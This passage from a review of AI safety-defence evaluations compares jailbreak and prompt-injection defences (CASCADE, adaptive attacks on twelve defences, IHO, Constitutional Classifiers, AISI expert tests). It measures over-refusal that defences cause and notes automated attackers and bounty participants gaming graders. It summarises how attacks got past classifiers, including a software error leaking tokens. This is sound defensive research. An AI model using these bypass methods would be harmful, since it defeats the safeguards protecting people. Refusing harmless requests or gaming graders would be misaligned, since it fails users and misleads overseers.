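where $A$ is the set of five attacks and the dash marks the rate with the defence. For utility, Luo and Han used AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the target's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers. Utility is the target's win rate, adjusted for length, and they report its percentage change.

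The best single defence was the input guard WildGuard, which cut attack success by 79.9% and utility by 9.6%. RPO, a string of text optimised to prevent jailbreaks, had the worst trade-off, cutting attack success by 2.2% and utility by 16.3%.

Combinations did better because different defences stop different attacks. A filter for unnatural text cut one attack's success rate on the model Vicuna from 93% to 1% but didn't reduce any of the other four, so its average reduction across the five was only 19%. ReNeLLM, the rewriting attack, still succeeded on about half the goals against a pair of input guards, and the SequentialBreak attack succeeded on 55–56% against a pair of output guards. With all four guards, the rates were 4% for ReNeLLM and 16–20% for SequentialBreak.

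Luo and Han recommend three combinations:

| Combination | Average cut in ASR | Change in utility | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six defences: Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the input, a reminder, then Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the output | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Four defences: Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the input, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the output | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
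| Two defences: Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

Two other pipelines cut slightly more, up to 98.2%, but lost over 14% of utility. A few of the underlying numbers look wrong. One attack never got past the two input guards but succeeded 3% of the time once two output guards were added, which should be impossible because a guard can only block. Correcting this would change the averages by about a point.

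The cuts come from two old models, Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, which Luo and Han chose partly because attacks on them succeed often. The utility figures come from three other models, so the table doesn't show both the cut and the loss for any single model.

Luo and Han then tried the three combinations on two newer small models, using 200 goals from HarmBench. They also counted refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Neither model refused any of these prompts without a defence.

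| Model and number of defences | Average cut in ASR | Change in utility | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, six | 100% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, four | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, two | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, six | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, four | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

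The reductions in attack success largely persisted, but neither model is near the frontier. In pilot runs on the strongest commercial models, the attacks almost never succeeded, so an added defence had little to prevent.

### What a percentage cut hides

A defence that reduces attack success from 2% to 1% and one that reduces it from 90% to 45% both achieve a 50% cut. On 200 goals, the first defence prevents two successes and the second prevents 90. Averaging these percentage cuts gives a weak attack as much influence as a strong one.

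This distorts the results for GPT-5.4 mini. Converting the published rates into numbers of goals gives:

| Attack | No defence | Four defences | Two defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 148 | 0 | 0 |
| DSN | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal suppression | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| SequentialBreak | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| ReNeLLM | 104 | 0 | 43 |
| Total | 281 | 3 | 44 |
| Average cut | | 92.3% | 90.4% |

The two combinations have almost the same average cut in attack success, but 3 attacks got past the four-defence combination and 44 got past the other. DSN had only four successes to begin with, so the one that remained against the four defences lowered that combination's average by 5 points. ReNeLLM's 43 remaining successes lowered the other's average by about 8 points. Pooling all the attacks before calculating the cut gives 98.9% for the four-defence combination and 84.3% for the other.

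The plain difference, $\text{ASR}_{\text{without}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{with}}$, has the opposite weakness. A defence that cuts a weak attack's success rate from 2% to zero has stopped it completely but scores only 2 percentage points. Publishing both rates lets readers calculate either measure.

Retries cause a different problem. Suppose a defence lowers the chance of success per try from 10% to 1%, independently for each try. An attacker then needs 100 tries on average instead of 10, so the defence has made success ten times as expensive. Whether this shows up in the success rate depends on how many tries the tester allows:

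| Tries allowed | ASR without the defence | ASR with it | Percentage cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 85% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000 | ~100% | 99.996% | 0.004% |

The defence looks excellent when the attacker gets one try but worthless when the attacker gets 1,000. It is nearly worthless against an attacker who can easily make 1,000 tries, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and suspends the account.

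CASCADE reports that a pair of output guards on Vicuna cut the success rate of a single pass through SequentialBreak's three templates from 51.7% of goals to 13.8%, a relative reduction of 73%. Over the full 36 calls, the guards cut the rate from 100% to 56%, a relative reduction of 44%.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

One of CASCADE's five attacks is called "Adaptive", after the paper that introduced it, but Luo and Han ran it as a fixed template copied from a public repository. They acknowledge that choosing attacks by their success on undefended models may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. Their selection also dropped TAP, which revises its prompts based on the target's replies.

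Nasr and colleagues follow the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues in assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. By their standard, a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

The study tested each defence with the attack expected to work best, chosen from four kinds: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human attackers. The search could make up to 800 queries per case, and the reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five tries for each request. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Successful attacks were checked by hand because automated attackers sometimes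 learned to exploit the scoring.

The 12 defences included prompts that tell the model to be careful, models trained on examples of attacks, filters, and schemes that hide a check from the attacker. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests. RPO, the optimised string that had done poorly in CASCADE, failed on 98%. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from about 2% under AgentDojo's fixed attack to 96% under an adaptive one.

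Seven of the defences can go on top of any agent. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, on 80 AgentDojo cases:

| Defence | ASR, fixed template | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
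| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The usual summary of this study is that adaptive attacks raised attack success against the defences from near 0% to over 90%. That comparison shows how misleading a fixed attack can be, but measuring the defence effect requires comparing each row with the first. MELON lowered attack success by 30 points under the fixed template and by 11 under the adaptive search. PIGuard lowered it by 30 and 29 points. PIGuard's relative reduction fell from 100% to 29%, although it stopped nearly the same share of all cases both times. It also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

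The query counts roughly indicate how much each defence added to attack cost. Without a defence, the median successful attack took 13 queries. PIGuard raised this to 46, and the other defences raised it to between 14 and 30. The medians exclude searches that never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed, especially against PIGuard. Even so, a few dozen queries won't deter many attackers.

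PromptGuard is the same small classifier as Prompt Guard 2, which is in all three of CASCADE's recommended combinations. It completely stopped two of the five attacks in CASCADE but hardly stopped even the fixed template on AgentDojo. This may be partly because AgentDojo's injections read like office messages, whereas the two jailbreaks it stopped in CASCADE use recognisable formulas.

GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks better than the other agents. The fixed template never worked on it, even without a defence, so a static test could not have shown any defence effect. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47–81% with one. The researchers expect that a larger budget would raise these rates but did not test this.

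MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the attacker's search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when it knew the design, so most of the success didn't depend on knowing the design.

### People as adaptive attackers

On 29 cases that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all of them. The human result pools attempts by hundreds of people, while the search result comes from one run. Of the three people who tried every case, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

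The competition also recorded how often individual submissions succeeded with and without a defence. In 17 of 30 pairings of a defence with a model, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. For instance, Spotlighting appeared to raise the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 28.8% to 43.7%. Only MELON lowered success rates fairly consistently, for five of six models.

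A defence like Spotlighting probably doesn't help attackers much. Participants chose which challenges to work on, and the scoring rewarded them for shortening a prompt that already worked, so someone who had solved a challenge might submit many successful variants. It is hard to vary only the defence when the attackers are human, and a success rate per submission mostly measures who took part and what they were trying to do.

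### Which defences survive

Studies from 2026 mostly agree that fixed attacks make defences look stronger than they are. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, the strongest defences in its static tests. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. In *AutoDojo*, adapting the attack raised its success rate against a defence called DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o mini and from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both rates more than doubled but stayed low, so the percentage change alone would exaggerate how much DRIFT weakened.

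Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside material. An injection can't add a step to a plan that already exists, so this design would have stopped the attack in most of their cases. These systems suit only a limited range of tasks; CaMeL, for example, completed no tasks on AgentDyn. *AutoDojo* makes a similar exception for CaMeL and a system called ROPE, which track where information came from. Rewording an injection doesn't help against them if their policies are correct.

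Ordinary code can also protect secrets that a model fails to protect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker eventually extracted secrets from every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. I suspect the filter works because the developer knows exactly what the secret is. Nobody can list every harmful answer in advance, so the result provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

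*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the defence's policy and optimises against it. Testers report how many harmful actions get through, how useful the agent remains compared with an undefended one, how often the system asks the user for approval, and how much overhead the monitor adds. Counting approvals matters because a system that asks about every action leaves the user to spot attacks.

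A failed adaptive attack does not necessarily show that a defence is robust. When *RAISED* tried an adaptive attack on its own defence and several others, the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero for most combinations of model and defence, so the attacker had no partial successes to learn from and could not improve. Although this could have been reported as an adaptive success rate of 0%, *RAISED* does not count it as robustness and claims only that its defence resists fixed attacks.

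So CASCADE's 97.4% is best read as the share of known jailbreaks that a layered set of filters would stop when attackers reuse those jailbreaks unchanged. That protection is useful because many attackers do no more than this, and Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. The figure doesn't measure how well the filters work against attackers who adapt to them. Combining defences might still help against such attackers, but the limited evidence is discouraging. The search beat PIGuard in 61% of cases when PIGuard protected ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and in 64% when it protected Meta SecAlign, the version of the same model trained to resist injections.

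### AutoAttack and the search for a successor

Tailoring an attack to each new defence takes skill and time, and researchers have little incentive to break their own defences. Research on image classifiers had the same problem until *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that RobustBench later adopted.

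Many earlier evaluations failed because the standard attack needs a step size, which is how far it moves the pixels each time, and a poor choice makes a weak classifier look strong. Some defences also flatten the signal the attack uses to choose which way to move. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two adjust their step size as they run, and one does not use this signal and searches at random. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

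AutoAttack relies on the variety of its four attacks and isn't revised for particular defences, so it isn't adaptive in the strict sense. One classifier kept 89.5% accuracy under one of the attacks and 0% under another, so a tester who had used only the first would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers with no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in 48 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them, and differed by 0.03 points in the other. One digit classifier fell from a reported 64% to zero. The adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 89.6% to 88.5%, so the test could be used to distinguish a working defence from a broken one.

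Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test that every new defence should pass, and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, which may be lower if a stronger or more specialised attack has been used.

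Language models had no equivalent until *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch et al., 2026) proposed Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). IHO trains an attacking model on which of its prompts drew the most harmful replies, as scored by a judge. It needs only the replies, so it works on products whose filters and internals are hidden. The word "adapting" in the title distinguishes IHO from attacks that a person designs for one defence.

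They gave nearly every attack 512 tries per request. Their results for Llama 3 8B, with and without Circuit Breakers, show how much a measured defence effect depends on the attack:

| Attack | ASR without the defence | ASR with it | Percentage cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 73% | 5% | 93% |
| PAIR | 33% | 5% | 85% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 72% | 13% | 82% |
| Inpainting | 58% | 32% | 45% |
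| IHO | 73% | 62% | 15% |

IHO was no better than Best-of-N, which just varies the characters of the request, on the undefended model, but it succeeded twelve times as often once the defence was in place. A tester who chose attacks by their success on undefended models, as Luo and Han did, would have had no reason to prefer IHO.

These rates come from StrongREJECT with a strict threshold, and IHO trains against the same judge, so it may learn to please the judge instead of causing harm. One of the authors therefore labelled a sample of the responses that the judge had passed, without knowing which attack had produced them. If a share $q$ of such responses is truly harmful, and the judge passed $m_i$ responses to the $i$-th of $n$ requests, the corrected rate is

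$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-q)^{m_i}.$$

Uncorrected rates were up to 213% too high. Circuit Breakers benefited most from the correction, but IHO remained clearly ahead of Inpainting, the untrained method it builds on. The formula treats the judge's mistakes as independent, so with $q=0.2$ and ten passed responses, it gives an 89% chance that at least one is harmful. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on every response to a given request, the true chance is lower and the corrected rates are still too high.

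The most realistic test was on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed filter. With 128 tries per request, IHO succeeded on 85.0% of requests when trained on GLM and on 92.5% when trained on a weaker open model, compared with 27.5% for the best competing attack. But an attacker trained on a weakly protected model did poorly against strongly protected ones, so a tester can't download one trained attacker and use it on every model, as one can with AutoAttack.

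The study was meant to include OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during early experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of testing. The study left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons. A standard test has a serious gap if outsiders can't run it on the best-protected products, although a company could still run it on its own products.

### What a defence costs its users

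*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces USEBench, which measures what ordinary users lose when a developer adds a defence. It has 570 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, about 3,000 jailbreak prompts, and 500 prompts that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. The team tested seven defences on seven models that are now old.

False refusals rose most. These are the shares of the 500 harmless-but-suspicious prompts that three of the models refused:

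| Model | No defence | Random character changes | Reminder to be responsible | Examples of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 36% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 15% | 38% | 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9% | 12% | 22% | 13% |

Half of the 500 prompts are labelled "controversial", so some of these refusals are arguably not mistakes. The increases are still large. Llama 2 refused 91% of the prompts when its instructions included examples of refusals, because it was refusing the examples instead of answering the user.

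Accuracy on the academic questions usually changed little, but two of the defences cut Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 2–3%. Another raised Mistral 7B's from 18% to 50%, because it taught the model to answer in the required format.

Mai and colleagues combine the three results into one score, the USEIndex:

$$\text{USEIndex}=\sqrt[3]{\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{ASR})\times(1-\text{false refusal rate})}$$

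Because the terms are multiplied, a model that refuses everything scores zero, however safe it is. The score was 0.63 with no defence, 0.65 with the best defence, a form of retraining called SafeUnlearn, and 0.31 with the worst, CST.

The comparison is unfair to some defences because they were tested on different models. CST was tested only on Llama 3, where attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time before any defence. By the formula, undefended Llama 3 scores about 0.80, so CST did even more damage than the published scores suggest. It raised false refusals from 19% to 95%. SafeUnlearn's score, by contrast, includes Mistral's improvement in formatting, which is unrelated to safety.

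Testing a defence only on ordinary tasks can miss over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found that two defences, the reminder and RPO, caused refusals on fewer than 1% of standard reasoning, maths and programming questions, but raised refusals on XSTest's borderline prompts by 8 and 16 points.

CASCADE's two measures of how defences affect ordinary use disagree. On the newer models, two input guards together refused only 1.2% of XSTest's prompts but lowered utility on ordinary instructions by 6–10%. The six-defence pipeline refused about 8% of the XSTest prompts and hardly affected utility. An input guard can only lower the quality of an answer by blocking the prompt, so the two guards must have blocked ordinary instructions far more often than prompts written to look dangerous, unless the measurement was faulty. Luo and Han don't explain this. A company's choice between the two pipelines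 would depend on which measure it trusted, and neither shows how often a pipeline would refuse the company's own customers.

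## Anthropic's classifiers: a deployed defence and its costs

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic puts around its models to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic measured the over-refusal they cause on its own customers' requests, which outside testers can't see. It also published separate figures for attack success, added computation and the time people spent attacking the system.

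*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the filters are built from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the constitution permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many harmful and harmless examples, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

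### Robustness and low cost came from different systems

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype on human attackers and a later version on automated attacks. Then, for a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version covering chemical weapons and published the results in a post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| System | Attack success without classifiers | With classifiers | Refusals | Added computation | Human attack time | Universal jailbreaks |
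|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 14% | 0.5% | 44% of traffic | High | About 4,720 hours | 0 |
| Later version | 86% | 4.4% | 0.38 points more | 23.7% | – | – |
| Public demo | – | – | – | – | About 3,700 hours | 1 |

The prototype withstood human attackers but refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The later version was practical to deploy, but the evidence for its robustness came from a set of jailbreaks fixed in advance. The demo version withstood attacks for five days. In the demo's last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

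The attack success rates without classifiers differ so much because the two sets of prompts were assembled differently. For the later version, Sharma and colleagues discarded any jailbreak that failed even on a model without refusal training. For the prototype, they took a random sample of the human attackers' prompts, many of which had changed the meaning of the question to get past the filters. Even a model without refusal training gave harmful help on only about 16% of that sample. The classifiers lowered attack success by 13.5 percentage points in the prototype's test and 81.6 in the later version's, but the relative reduction was about 95% in both.

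The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The refusal rate also depends on how many subjects the filters cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied the later method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic.

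### Human time and bounties as a cost

For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. About 183 actively took part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist taken from an unrestricted model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unrestricted model's. No report passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six.

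Sharma and colleagues care about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If someone has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. The 60% comes from their most successful participant. The calculation is a simplification, because real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty.

Human attackers can invent methods that no fixed test set contains, and they test the whole product. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier had worked, though an attacker would still have got the answers.

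Participants in a bounty also direct their effort towards whatever earns the reward. In most of the highest-scoring reports, they had either reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless or obtained very long answers that happened to cover the checklist. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these participants had mainly exploited the grading and that many of their answers were much less useful than their scores indicate.

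The pay was modest for skilled work. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in rewards for the prototype, about $20 per estimated hour, and $55,000 for the demo, about $15 an hour. It announced the demo's first prizes only on the third day. An unclaimed bounty may mean that the task is too hard, or that the people who could do it had better-paid work.

The hours are estimates. Sharma and colleagues divided the programme into short periods, counted those in which a participant sent at least one query, and multiplied the count by the length of a period. They chose the length that best matched the hours reported by 69 participants, who may have overstated their time. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Anthropic usually describes the test as "over 3,000 hours".

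Finding no universal jailbreak in that time gives only a lower bound on the hours needed to find one. The rule of three, applied to hours instead of candidates, puts the average at 1,570 hours or more. This assumes that every hour is equally likely to bring success, no matter who spends it. But the average active participant spent about 26 hours, so if a universal jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of sustained work, thousands of hours split among 183 people could easily miss it. A few experts might also need far less time than the average.

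Some conditions made attacking easier than it would be in practice. In the demo, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout, although it could normally investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as it found them.

### Four versions under the same kind of attack

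Attackers could get past the two original classifiers by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless when read alone. Such attacks can also reduce the model's capability. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2%, to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

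Reading both took 50% more computation, so Anthropic next tried two stages. A classifier that needed little computation checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a better one. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

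| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Added computation (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

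A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets at least six of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table, a jailbreak is universal only if it gets all eight answered. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a threshold of 75%, or six of eight, so by that standard every high-risk vulnerability in the table would be universal, including the one in the production system.

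The saving in computation is the clearest result. If the previous generation of classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the production system adds less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two papers measured different set-ups.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older figure was the increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, for filters that covered only chemical weapons. Their last-generation system refused 0.073% of traffic, and the production system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. All these rates include requests the filters were right to block, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower.

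The evidence on robustness is thin because the vulnerability counts are so small. If the production system were as weak as the last generation, participants would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test conditions for the two newest systems, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing half the questions and giving participants sample questions with checklists. These changes should have helped attackers, so the real improvement may be larger than the difference in rates.

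People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system, and the person who found its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours. The 30-hour figure alone understates the time an attack takes, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. For a universal jailbreak, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 580 hours. This bound is weaker than the prototype's 1,570 hours only because attackers spent less time on the production system.

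The two-stage system's measured robustness depended on who attacked it. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) later reported an automated attack that got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers with 660,000 queries and $330, and past the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 800,000 queries and $210. The dollar figures exclude the researchers' time. One success in 660,000 queries is 0.0015 per thousand, less than a third of the production system's rate in the table. Counting vulnerabilities per query can therefore make a system look stronger when attackers automate their work, even if the attack is cheap.

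### How long experts take

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own experts attack the leading models and records how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and over 7 hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

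That ratio compares different kinds of work. The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a weakness that was already public, whereas the 7 hours included inventing a new jailbreak. Whoever discovered the public weakness may also have spent hours on it. The difference in time is real for an attacker, but it could shrink once someone publishes a working method for the later system.

The time needed to find a jailbreak also varies between models of the same age, and between subjects. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also says open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which models and subjects it chooses to protect. Its experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, and the jailbroken systems'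 answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Expert time is easier to interpret than a bounty because the attackers are skilled, motivated and available. But it still depends on a few people and what they have learned from earlier tests. A novice would probably take far longer to develop the same attack, as AISI acknowledges. The 7 hours and the 1,736 hours can't be compared directly because they come from tests of different systems that measured success differently.

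### Success rates with and without safeguards

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report that accompanied the model in February 2026, includes success rates for prompt injection by number of tries, with and without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that a single try against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 tries, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 tries failed even without safeguards.

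At 200 tries, the defence effect is 21.5 points, a relative reduction of 27%. The safeguards doubled the share of cases that withstood all 200 tries, from 21.4% to 42.9%. These figures are much more informative than the 17.8% for someone protecting an agent from a persistent attacker.

As with jailbreak requests, some cases must be much harder to attack than others. If every try had the same 17.8% chance of success in every case, attacks would have succeeded in practically all cases within 200 tries.

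The percentages match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have contained only 14 cases. If so, the measured defence effect comes from three of them, and another set of cases could easily produce a different result.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in an April 2026 system card, resisted injections much better. The notes on that card in *Prompt Injection Robustness* give a success rate of 0.43% for one try at a computer-use agent, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. On a separate benchmark called ART, the rate rose from 0.6% with one try to 4.8% with 100. If every case had been equally vulnerable, 100 tries would have succeeded about 45% of the time. Elsewhere the notes put the one-try rate at 0.1%, which would imply about 10% with 100 tries. Both predictions are well above 4.8%, so most of the risk seems to lie in a few cases, and repeating the attack seems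 to gain little on the rest. The most vulnerable Gemini model in the same comparison reached 75.6% with 100 tries.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models can show that a product has improved, but not whether the improvement came from better training or better filters. Testing the same model with its safeguards on and off separates the two effects.

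Anthropic now sells something close to such a pair. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Running the same attacks on both would keep capability fixed and measure the effect of those safeguards. But only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos, so most outsiders can't run this test.

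The developers are testing their own systems in all these cases. They can switch off safeguards and examine real traffic, but they also choose the attacks, the judge, the number of tries and which results to publish. They may also judge other people's attacks. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. That may well be right, but a developer has an interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic did let the UK and US government institutes and FAR.AI attack versions of the newer classifiers, and it disclosed that experts had broken the two-stage system. Outside testers could check the size of the defence effect if they had access to the model with and without its safeguards.

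## Attack and defence strength as ratings and slopes

A success rate describes one attack on one model, so ten attacks and ten models produce a hundred rates. Several groups have tried to replace these rates with one number for each attack's strength and one for each model's. If this worked, a tester could predict how well an attack would do against a model even if nobody had tested that pair.

Subtracting a defence's strength from an attack's strength doesn't work on the success rates themselves, because they have to stay between 0% and 100%. An improvement that adds 30 points to a 50% rate has no room to add 30 points to a 90% rate. Researchers therefore usually work with log-odds,

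$$\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which can take any value. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so it moves the rate a lot in the middle of the range and very little near the ends.

The two 50% cuts compared earlier also differ in log-odds. Going from 90% to 45% lowers the log-odds by 2.4, while going from 2% to 1% lowers them by 0.7.

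### One rating per attack and one per model

If attack $i$ has rating $A_i$ and model $j$ has defence rating $D_j$, the simplest formula for the success rate $p_{ij}$ is

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij})=A_i-D_j.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from the results of their games. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same formula with larger numbers. As *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between things that AI models have built, explains, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. For an attack rated $R_A$ against a defence rated $R_D$, the Elo version is

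$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_D)/400}}.$$

Suppose attack X succeeds on 50% of requests against model M and 20% against model N. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on M and 1 to 4 on N, so N's defence rating is higher by $\ln 4\approx1.39$, or 241 Elo points. Attack Y succeeds on 80% of requests against M, which is odds of 4 to 1, so its attack rating is 241 points higher than X's. Y's higher attack rating offsets N's higher defence rating, so the formula predicts that Y will succeed on 50% of requests against N.

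Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every attack and every model leaves all predictions unchanged, so a defence rating of 1,300 is uninformative by itself. For the same reason, ratings from two leaderboards that have no attack or model in common are not comparable. *ArtifactArena* fixes its own scale by setting the average rating to 1,000.

The formula also assumes that Y beats X by the same margin on every model. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the same kind of assumption, fitted matches between about 200 chess programs poorly.

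### Testing the assumption on CASCADE's table

Before testing any defences, Luo and Han ran their 19 attacks on six undefended models. These are some of the success rates, as percentages of 100 harmful goals. "Calls" is the most calls each attack could make to the target per goal.

| Attack | Calls | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
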